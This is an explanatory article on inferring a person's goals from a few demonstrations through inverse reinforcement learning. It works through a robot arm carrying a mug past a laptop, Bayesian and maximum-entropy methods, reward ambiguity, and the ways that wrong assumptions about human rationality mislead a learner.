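# Inferring what a person wants from a few demonstrations

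## The task of inferring a goal from a few demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a machine a task by performing it, instead of programming each movement or writing a formula that defines success. The machine may be a robot arm, a car, or a language model that operates a computer. Usually the person demonstrates the task a few times, perhaps adds a short instruction, and then expects the machine to perform the task alone in situations that differ from those demonstrated. To do that, the machine has to infer what the person was trying to achieve.

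An example from *Masked IRL* by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) illustrates most of the difficulty. A robot arm hands a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Suppose the laptop is on the left and the person is on the right. The user guides the arm along one path, which curves to the right, and says "Stay away."

The demonstrated path keeps the mug clear of the laptop, so the user may be worried about spilling coffee on it. But the path also runs close to the person, so the user may want the mug within reach. Both could be true. A very literal learner might even conclude that the user likes curves. That would be a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that holds in the demonstration but is no part of what the user wants. The instruction to stay away doesn't specify whether to avoid a laptop, a table or a person, but reading it together with the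 path narrows the choice.

### States, features and rewards

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Hwang and colleagues describe it with 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as a small turn of its joints. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

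A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, as a sequence of states and actions. In the mug example, each demonstration is a table of 399 numbers covering 21 moments along a path. The actions appear as the changes from one moment to the next. For a language model, a demonstration is a piece of finished work, such as an email the user has written.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores states by how well they serve the person's goal. If the person cares about the laptop, states with the mug far from it score high. The learner never observes this function, only behaviour that presumably serves the person's goal.

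The reward usually depends on *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, because few people care about the 19 raw coordinates. Hwang and colleagues use five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar task, in which an arm must hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics. They use about 95 yes-or-no features, some of which record whether an object is electronic. A learner with that feature could apply what it learned about laptops to phones, unlike a learner that only has "distance from the laptop".

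A *state abstraction* is a description of the state that keeps only what matters for the task. If only the laptop matters, the six of the 19 numbers that give the positions of the hand and the laptop are enough. The feature "distance from the laptop" then reduces those six numbers to one.

The simplest way to build a reward out of features is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

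Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. A positive weight means the person wants more of that feature, a negative weight means they want less, and zero means they don't care. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and they determine how much of one feature the person would give up for another. Hwang and colleagues allow three values: +1 for wanting to be near something, −1 for avoiding it and 0 for indifference. With five features, this gives 243 combinations, or 242 possible preferences about how to carry a mug across a table after excluding the combination where every weight is zero.

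### Copying the path or inferring the reward

*Imitation learning* means learning a policy from demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner fits a rule that reproduces the person's action in each recorded state, without inferring the action's purpose. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The learner then works out which actions score well under that reward.

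The difference becomes clear when someone moves the laptop to the right of the table, next to the person. An arm that replays the demonstrated path now carries hot coffee over the laptop. A cloned policy that takes the laptop's position as an input could in principle do better, but the single demonstration has the laptop in only one position, so it doesn't show how the movement should change when the laptop moves.

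An agent with a reward function can instead score the alternatives. The table below shows example scores based on invented numbers. "Closeness" is averaged over a path and runs from 0 to 1. Originally, the left-hand path has closeness 0.8 to the laptop and 0.2 to the person, and the right-hand path has 0.2 to the laptop and 0.8 to the person. After the move, the left-hand path has closeness 0.2 to both, and the right-hand path has 0.8 to both.

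| Inferred goal | Weights (laptop, person) | Original layout: left / right | Laptop moved: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | (−1, 0) | −0.8 / −0.2, goes right | −0.2 / −0.8, goes left |
| Stay near the person | (0, +1) | 0.2 / 0.8, goes right | 0.2 / 0.8, goes right |
| Both, equally | (−1, +1) | −0.6 / 0.6, goes right | 0 / 0, a tie |

All three goals explain the demonstration perfectly, but they no longer all lead to the same path once the laptop moves. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't guarantee the right behavior. An agent that inferred "stay near the person" carries the coffee over the laptop, just as the copying arm does. The tie in the last row shows another problem. Even an agent that knows which two features matter can't choose a path until it knows how much each one counts.

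Considering only three candidates also understates the ambiguity. All five features together give 242 possible preferences. If closeness to the face follows closeness to the person, and the two paths are equal on the table and the mug's orientation, 90 of those preferences favour the path that the user showed.

Whether more demonstrations can correct a wrong guess depends on what they show and which features the learner uses. Ten more demonstrations with the laptop in its old place would still fit all three goals in the table equally well, but a single demonstration with the laptop on the right would separate the first two. If the learner's features left out the laptop, no number of demonstrations would teach it to avoid laptops in general.

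*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), makes the same contrast with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere. Cloning also suffers from what the textbook calls covariate shift. Each small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's route, into states with fewer examples, where the next error is likely to be larger.

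Copying still has advantages. It needs no list of features, and Gammelli and colleagues credit it with simplicity and broad applicability. Most IRL methods alternate between adjusting the reward and finding a policy that does well under it, which can take a lot of computation. This extra work may bring very little benefit when the new situation closely resembles the old one. The advantage of a reward function is transfer. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a learned reward remains a useful starting point for another agent in mildly different circumstances, such as one that meets additional states.

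### Origins

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. As in the mug example, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, an ambiguity they called degeneracy. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (2018), in The Gradient, gives the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. This is the 243rd combination, the one missing from the 242. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the researchers supplied it, and the behaviour itself gives no evidence that the person's real reward is the one with the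 sharpest separation.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004) made the practical case for the method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and other factors, and a hand-written reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could confidently specify those weights. Showing a learner how to drive is far easier, but the learner can't simply replay the drive because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng assumed the weighted-sum reward above and set out to learn from demonstrations how to drive.

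In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a car drove on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic, and 15 features described its lane and its distance to the nearest car. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the learned weights were −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned weight on collisions was +0.234. Judging by eye, Abbeel and Ng found that the learned policies reproduced every style.

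The nice driver was also supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the learned weights barely show this preference, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their theory guarantees a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, but not that the weights behind it match the expert's own. That is enough for more driving on the same simulated highway, but the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that uses the weights in a new environment.

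One experiment compared reward learning with direct copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards in a few regions. The copying method repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. The reward learner needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, but it had an advantage because its features were the same regions that determined the hidden reward.

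### Why the number of demonstrations matters

A user could keep moving the laptop and showing new paths until only one goal remained possible, but each demonstration takes time, and estimates of how much vary. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that one demonstration by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, takes about 48 seconds, including resetting the scene. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation takes two people and yields 38 demonstrations per person-hour, or about 95 seconds of one person's time per demonstration. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent four eight-hour days collecting 600 demonstrations, or 6.4 minutes of one person's time for each, including preparation and breaks.

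For the mug task, collecting ten demonstrations for each of the 242 preferences would take 32 hours at the fastest of those rates and 258 hours at the slowest. Nobody would collect that many, but a milder version of the problem arises for a robot in a home or an office, because a different user may want the mug carried differently and the next task may have nothing to do with mugs.

Synthetic data reduces the human effort needed for each example. *Real2Sem2Real* turns about a minute of human work into 2,000 simulated episodes. These can help a robot learn to grip and move, but because they all come from one human recording, they add no further evidence about which goal the person had in mind.

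Even an agent that understands ordinary language can't rely on instructions alone, because they leave out details. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, gives the example of "put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes or that the jars belong against one side of the fridge. Paxton suggests that the ideal specification might be a single demonstration on the same hardware, since it shows exactly how the robot should move at each instant. Hwang and colleagues are less optimistic about demonstrations, which they say show how to do a task but not what matters about it. The two views are partly compatible. A demonstration shows the movement precisely for the layout where it took place. The agent also needs to know which parts of that movement to keep when the fridge is full or the laptop has moved, and a demonstration gives much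 less information about that.

Omissions are also dangerous, and users can easily overlook this. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, stress that an agent optimises only the features in its reward function and is indifferent to everything else. A person therefore has to convey both what to do and the much larger set of things to leave alone. If the robot learns a weight of zero for the laptop, it will carry coffee over the laptop whenever that shortens its path by a few centimetres.

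A wrong goal that fits the demonstrations is hard for the user to catch early, because it produces the right behaviour in every situation the user has shown. The mistake appears later, when the laptop is in a different place. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) formalised this problem with an agent that serves one person through a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration each time it surprises that person by acting worse than the person would have. The agent aims to keep the number of surprises low. Because each new demonstration arrives only after the agent has made a mistake, this approach is less acceptable when a mistake could soak a laptop than when it would only misplace a jar.

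### Demonstrations per task and data used beforehand

Claims about learning from "a few" examples can refer either to the number of demonstrations a user must give for a new task or to all the data used to build the system beforehand, across every task. The number of demonstrations can be very small because the system was built with an enormous amount of earlier data.

Wojciechowska (2026), in *Rewolucja w robotyce?*, reports that GEN-1.5, a robot model from the company Generalist AI, attempts a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. GEN-1.5 is a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad body of data. Such datasets can be very large. Xiaomi (2026), for example, trained its own robot foundation model on 100,000 hours of manipulation recordings made without a robot, then on a mix that included more than 7,200 hours of robot data from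 real homes.

The mug example also relies on earlier training data, though less of it. Hwang and colleagues give their reward model ten demonstrations of a new user's preference, but they first train it on 400 demonstrations, ten for each of 40 other preferences.

It is harder to determine how much the earlier data contributes. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) compares robot models on five new tasks, with 50 demonstrations for unscrewing a cap and 20 for each of the others. The two pretrained models learned several of the tasks to some degree, while a model without pretraining scored near zero on all five. This is decent evidence that a model can learn much from 20 demonstrations only if it has had earlier training, though the unpretrained model was a different system, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. Pretraining also wasn't enough for every task, as no model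 fully inserted a screw in ten attempts.

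## What one demonstration tells the learner

Of the 242 possible preferences in the mug task, 90 favour the path that the user showed. A learner can treat those that favour it strongly as more likely than those that favour it only slightly, because a person with a slight preference would more often have shown a different path. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning turns these differences in strength into probabilities.

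### From prior to posterior

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which treats each of the person's actions as evidence about the reward. The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any demonstration. When there is no other information, they use a uniform prior, which gives all rewards within some range the same probability. If most states probably don't matter, they suggest a prior concentrated around zero. For a dungeon game, they built a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, since a locked door makes no difference once the player has the treasure. A learner can also get its prior from earlier tasks, which a later section covers.

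The *likelihood* is the probability of the person's actions if a given reward were the true one. It depends on the value of each action, written Q*(s, a). This is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The probability of choosing that action is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q*(s, b))

The denominator sums the same expression over every action b the person could have taken. This rule, called a *softmax*, makes better actions exponentially more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at very high values they almost always take the best action. A wrong β distorts the inference, as the next section explains.

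Bayes' rule then combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π P(a | s, R)

The product runs over every state and action in the demonstrations, and ∝ means the learner then rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying treats the person's choices as independent of one another for a given reward.

### One mug and three goals

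Suppose the laptop is now in the middle of the table and the person sits on the left. The arm can go around the laptop on the left or right, or take the short path straight over it. The learner considers three goals with equal priors, sets β to 2 and treats each path as a single action. The user demonstrates the left path.

| Goal | Score of left / right / short | Chance of showing "left" | Posterior after one demonstration | After "left" again, same scene | After "left" again, person now on the right |
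|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Stay near the person | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Take the short path | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The softmax gives a path that scores 1 a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and a path that scores 0 a weight of 1. Someone avoiding the laptop therefore demonstrates "left" with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1), or 0.47. For someone who wants the mug near the person, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 0.79. Dividing each probability by the total of 1.36 gives the posterior.

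Both goals give "left" the highest score, but choosing it is much stronger evidence for staying near the person. A user who only cared about the laptop could just as well have gone right. That second good option makes the denominator larger for the laptop goal, which lowers the probability of "left".

If the user repeats the demonstration in the same scene, the formula counts a second coincidence and the gap widens. After ten identical demonstrations, the odds would be about 180 to 1 in favour of staying near the person. That confidence is justified only if a user avoiding the laptop would choose afresh between left and right each time. But people have habits, and a user who settled on the left once, perhaps because it felt easier, will go left all ten times. The formula will then count one choice as ten independent ones, and each further repeat will make the error worse.

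Now the person moves to the right of the table, and the user still shows "left". Only "right" would keep the mug near the person, so the chance of "left" under that goal falls from 0.79 to 0.11. The posterior probability that the user wants to avoid the laptop rises to 0.70.

Varied scenes can teach more than repetition because people are consistent. A user who habitually goes left to avoid the laptop and a user who goes left to be near the person behave identically in the old scene, however often they repeat themselves, but differently once the person moves. The table doesn't show this advantage, because under the formula's assumptions the old and new scenes are equally informative in advance. A user avoiding the laptop should go right about half the time in the old scene too, and a single "right" there would have shifted the odds between the two goals just as far. A later section discusses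 how an agent can actively look for scenes that help distinguish between goals.

### Sampling from the posterior

A computer can easily score all 242 preferences in the mug task one by one. That stops working when the weights can take any value, or when every state has its own reward. The total needed to rescale the posterior then becomes an integral over many dimensions that usually has no exact solution.

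Ramachandran and Amir address this with PolicyWalk, a random walk through the possible rewards. The learner starts from a random reward and repeatedly considers a slightly different one. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the learner moves to it. If it has a lower one, the learner moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the current one's, and otherwise stays put. The total that the learner couldn't compute cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and the learner keeps the visited rewards as samples.

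Each step requires solving a planning problem to get the action values for the new reward. PolicyWalk saves computation by keeping the best policy for the current reward and updating it only when the new reward makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a newer sampler, ValueWalk, which works with the values directly and computes the reward from them by subtraction.

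Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrations came from two imperfect simulated agents, one that hadn't finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian learner got closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, and its policies were closer to optimal. This suggests the method can tolerate some mistakes in demonstrations, although simulated mistakes may not resemble human ones.

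### Scoring whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a probability to each complete path:

P(path | w) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

Here f is the list of feature totals along the path, w is the list of weights, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. There is no separate β because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β.

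Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula by looking for a probability distribution over paths that matches the average features of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. To find the weights, the learner compares the features in the demonstrations with those its model predicts, adjusts the weights, and repeats until they agree. This produces one best set of weights, whereas Bayesian IRL produces a distribution. A learner can still combine the path formula with a prior to get a posterior, as in the mug calculation above, which treated each path as one choice.

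The methods give different probabilities when a path involves several decisions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Scoring whole paths gives each route a third of the probability. Scoring one action at a time splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The difference is very small in the mug example. If the right-hand and short paths shared their first stretch, the posterior after one demonstration would be 0.33, 0.59 and 0.08 instead of 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08. It can matter more in a road network, which has many more junctions.

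In a test on Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the whole-path model was trained on about 1,850 trips and then predicted the routes of 7,403 others. Its predictions overlapped the real routes for 78.8% of their distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved the predictions considerably more than the choice between the two formulas did.

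The 2008 version handles chance events only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles them properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL. This version returns to a softmax over actions, but the value of an action now reflects all the good ways to continue, not only the best one. In the route example, the shared road gets two thirds of the probability because it leads to two routes, so each route again gets a third.

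### What perfect behaviour leaves open

The degeneracy that Ng and Russell described remains even with unlimited demonstrations from a person who never makes a mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data.

Perfect behaviour never shows how strongly a person cares overall, because it depends only on the relative weights. Mistakes can show this, since people who follow the softmax make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But the learner has to know β, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the scale of the weights by convention, making their absolute values add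 up to 1.

Another is *reward shaping*, which adds bonuses that cancel out:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s′ is the next state, Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Arriving in a state adds a bonus, and leaving it a step later subtracts the same amount after discounting. The total reward of every path from a given starting point therefore changes by the same amount, so the same path remains best.

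The demonstrations also provide little information about situations the person avoided. A user who always steers around the laptop shows that passing over it is worse, but not whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. Brown and Niekum give an example with a grid of white and red cells. One demonstration shows that red is less desirable than white, but not by how much. The most likely reward makes red only marginally worse, so an agent that plans with it takes more risk with the red cells when it starts from a new position. Demonstrations provide no evidence about situations that nobody could have reached while giving them.

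A fallible person can reveal more than a perfect one, because how often someone makes a mistake indicates how bad the mistake is, and a perfect person makes none. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes how much the reward can still vary when the learner knows the person's policy exactly. If the person follows a softmax with a known β and visits every state, the reward is determined up to shaping, which leaves one free number per state. If the person always acts optimally, the reward of every action in every state has some room to vary.

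### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

An agent that works in the same environment as the person usually doesn't need to know which of the rewards that fit the demonstration is the right one. The demonstrated behaviour is optimal under all of them, so the agent loses nothing by repeating it. The exception is when a different behaviour is equally good under the reward the agent has inferred. For example, an agent that has inferred "avoid the laptop" may go right in the original scene, which disappoints a user who wanted the mug nearby.

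The differences can become serious in a changed environment. Suppose a shaped reward adds 5 points for the command "swing left", which moves the arm to the left side of the table, and deducts 5 points for any command given from there. On the original arm the points cancel, ignoring discounting. On a new arm with a jammed joint, the command leaves the arm where it is, so the agent can collect 5 points each time it repeats the command. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result that shaped rewards producing identical behaviour under the old dynamics can produce different behaviour under new ones. The problem arises when the reward depends only on the state and the command. A bonus that depends on where the arm ends up would cancel on the new arm too, but the demonstrations contain no jammed joints from which to learn that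 dependence.

Observing the person in more than one environment helps narrow down the reward, as moving the person did in the mug example. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observations from two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to an added constant. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as five, also helps because it rules out most shaped rewards, but the learner then depends on having the right features.

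### Choosing one reward to act on

In the meantime, the agent has to act. After one demonstration, its posterior is 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08. In a new layout, the person is sitting behind the laptop. One route passes over the laptop and scores 1 for staying near the person and 0 for avoiding the laptop. A detour scores 0.8 for staying near the person and 1 for avoiding the laptop. Neither route is the short path.

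An agent that acts on the most probable goal carries the coffee over the laptop. Choi and Kim (2011) use the most probable reward in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework. But the route over the laptop scores only 0.58 when averaged over the posterior, while the detour scores 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.58, or about 0.8. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward also has the lowest expected policy loss, so the agent can average the rewards first and plan once. However, the average depends on scoring all three goals from 0 to 1, a convention the user never confirmed.

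A more cautious agent can choose the option with the smallest loss under the least favourable reward that fits the data, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the user acted perfectly, "left" rules out the short-path goal and leaves the other two. The route over the laptop could then lose a full point, and the detour at most 0.2. This worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for the task, so a large value is a reason to ask for more feedback. When the task is to output a reward, the reward with the smallest worst-case loss may, surprisingly, not fit the demonstrations itself.

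Worst-case reasoning can give too much weight to far-fetched goals. Brown and Niekum instead sample rewards from the posterior and estimate a limit that a policy's loss stays below under, for example, 95% of them. They tested this by ranking three driving policies from a single 100-step demonstration of collision-free driving. Their method correctly put a safe driver first, a driver who ignored other cars second and one who tried to hit them last. A worst-case method that ignored how probable each reward was put the safe driver last, because that driver kept to the right lane and the demonstrator hadn't. So one demonstration can be enough to reject a dangerous policy, at least when the features include collisions.

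Averaging the compatible rewards requires a prior, even when there is no prior knowledge to base it on. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. They propose a prior that weights all policies equally in the original environment, and derive the exact average of the compatible rewards. For a person who acts optimally, this average is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the alternatives. Their algorithm gives every action the same intermediate score in states that the demonstrations don't include.

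For maximum causal entropy IRL, the average for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Rawat and Rust use the same formula as an example of a reward that fits behaviour perfectly but can still be wrong and lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, agents using these averages mostly tried to replay the demonstrated actions, which is a sensible default but close to copying. The method also treats every state separately. In the mug task, every state with the laptop in a new place would be unvisited, so all actions there would score the same and the scores would give the arm no basis for choosing a side.

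## Assumptions about how people act on their goals

The softmax formula in the previous section assumes that a person knows where each action leads, pursues the same goal throughout, and makes mistakes at random, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. A learner can use a different assumption, but it needs one, because what an action reveals about a person's goal depends on what they believed and how well they chose. For example, a user who carries coffee over a laptop may not care about the laptop, or they may have failed to notice it or misjudged the height of the arm.

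Wehner's *Data for IRL*, a post about the data a learner would need to infer human values, collects cases where the usual assumption misleads. If someone takes the long way because they don't know about a shortcut, the learner infers that something along the long route attracts them. If a risk-averse person turns down a gamble with a higher average payoff, the learner infers that they value the safe outcome more. If a person with an addiction takes a drug, the learner infers that they care little about their long-term health. The post also covers missing features (discussed in a later section), which can cause equally confident errors.

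### Confidence in the wrong goal

In the earlier scene with three paths, the laptop is in the middle of the table and the person sits on the left. A user who wants to avoid the laptop, but wrongly believes that the arm can't reach the right-hand side, would see only two options, the left path and the short path over the laptop. They would probably go left. A user with the same false belief who wanted the mug near the person would probably go left too. With β at 2, each would do so with probability 0.88, so the demonstration doesn't help distinguish the two goals.

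However, the learner assumes that the user considered all three paths. The odds in favour of "stay near the person" therefore reach 180 to 1 after ten demonstrations and about 32,000 to 1 after twenty, as they did for the user who went left out of habit. The arithmetic is correct, but Bayes' rule moves probability towards the goal that best predicts the behaviour under the assumed model, which can be the wrong goal when the model is wrong.

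Moving the person to the right would help here too. But suppose the user cares about the laptop and wrongly believes it has a waterproof cover. They will take the short path over the laptop in every layout, so every new layout will add to the evidence that they don't care.

### Setting the rationality parameter

Brown and Niekum tested what happens when β doesn't suit the demonstrator. They generated 200 random 9×9 grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain, whose rewards the learner had to infer. At each step, the simulated demonstrator had a 20% chance of taking a random action and otherwise took the best one. The learner used these demonstrations to compute an upper limit on its policy loss, and Brown and Niekum checked how often the actual loss stayed below it.

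With β above 1 and up to 10, the limits were highly accurate and tighter than those of a worst-case method. At β = 50, the learner often underestimated its loss because it treated the demonstrations as nearly perfect and fitted the reward to their random errors. For example, suppose a step is 0.1 worse than the best one in total reward. At β = 5, the softmax makes that step 61% as likely as the best one, so the learner can treat it as a mistake. At β = 50, the step is less than 1% as likely, so the learner favours rewards that make the step a good choice.

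A setting of 50 was within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators. Very low values also have a drawback, because they give looser limits. Brown and Niekum left open how to choose β for a particular person and task. They mention a method that estimates it from many demonstrations of differing quality, but this is little help to a learner with a handful of similar ones.

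Using a single β also means assuming that the person takes equal care over everything. A user concentrating on the laptop may let the mug tilt, and a learner with one β could conclude that tilting doesn't matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gives each feature its own rationality value. It also uses different values for a user's first demonstrations and for those given after a prompt to attend to a neglected feature. The values were tuned against simulated human feedback, so it is unclear how well they describe how real people divide their attention.

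### Errors that remain with unlimited demonstrations

Given unlimited data, a wrong β is fairly harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that the softmax model tolerates any error in β. As the previous section explained, changing β is equivalent to rescaling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This didn't help Brown and Niekum's learner, because it fixed the overall scale of the weights and had limited data. The simulated mistakes were also equally likely however much reward they lost, whereas the softmax makes worse mistakes less likely.

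Other errors persist. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who acts as if pursuing a slightly wrong reward, the same one in every environment. Once the learner has enough demonstrations to be roughly right, its policy loss in a new environment is at most about

A/n + B · ε + C

Here n is the number of demonstrations and ε is the demonstrator's own policy loss. C covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no demonstrated environment reveals. A and B are constants, ignoring logarithmic factors. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. The full expression is an upper limit, so the learner may outperform the demonstrator, but no number of demonstrations guarantees it.

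Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions about a person still let a learner infer what the person wants, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour can't be wrong in any way. One that assumes softmax behaviour can be wrong in several ways, and one that uses maximum causal entropy IRL falls between the two, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But all three fail if the discount factor or the model of what the actions do is even slightly wrong.

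Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong because of reward shaping. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves identically under two rewards that differ by a shaping bonus calculated with 0.9. A learner that assumes 0.91 infers the same reward in both cases because the behaviour is the same, but the two rewards aren't equivalent under 0.91. If the bonus is large, the inferred reward is badly wrong for at least one of them. Researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and people don't discount at a constant rate.

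These results describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and a reward built from five features leaves little room for large shaping bonuses. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of the person caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them. So improving the model is still worthwhile, even though a small mistake isn't guaranteed to have a small effect.

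### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer people's preferences from a series of decisions, such as when to trade in a car, to predict how those people would respond to a new tax. Rawat and Rust point out that these models often use the same softmax as IRL but explain it differently. Economists assume that a person always picks the best option, and that their choices look random only because they respond to things the observer can't see.

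A user who takes an odd path may have made a mistake, or may have noticed a puddle that the robot's sensors missed. The robot would observe the same path in either case, but it shouldn't repeat a mistake, whereas if the user had a reason, it should try to find out what that was.

Economists also acknowledge that behaviour reveals little about beliefs. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, someone's behaviour is fully described by 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each state. Describing their rewards, discount factor and beliefs about where each action leads takes about 300. Many combinations therefore fit the behaviour perfectly, and economists narrow them down with assumptions.

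One such assumption is *rational expectations*, the idea that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The economist can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happened. This assumption would fail for the user who believes in the waterproof cover. Economists may also assume they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*. For example, they may set the reward to zero when a reader gives up on a serialised story. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, however well the model fits past behaviour.

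Sometimes a person's goal is obvious and only their beliefs have to be inferred. Professional tennis players want to win, so Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose study Rawat and Rust describe, could use servers' choices of direction to infer how the servers thought each choice affected their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Similarly, an agent that already knew the laptop mattered to the user could treat a path over it as a sign that the user thinks it is protected. The agent would have to learn that the laptop matters from something other than the demonstrations.

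### Separating mistakes from preferences

An agent that is supposed to do better than the person it learns from has to distinguish the person's mistakes from their good decisions, while an agent that only has to match the person can copy both. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that making this distinction would be difficult even without practical obstacles. In Christiano's *easy goal inference problem*, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

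The table predicts everything the person will do. If the user's hand always dips near the laptop, the table includes the dip, but it doesn't show whether an agent should dip too. A perfectly accurate model of the person leads to perfect imitation. To improve on the person's behaviour, an agent needs a separate account of which parts are mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Training a model to predict behaviour more accurately can't supply this account, because the table already predicts perfectly and still lacks it. Christiano also doubts that people are rational agents with some noise added, and suspects that cognitive science may show that the question wasn't well defined.

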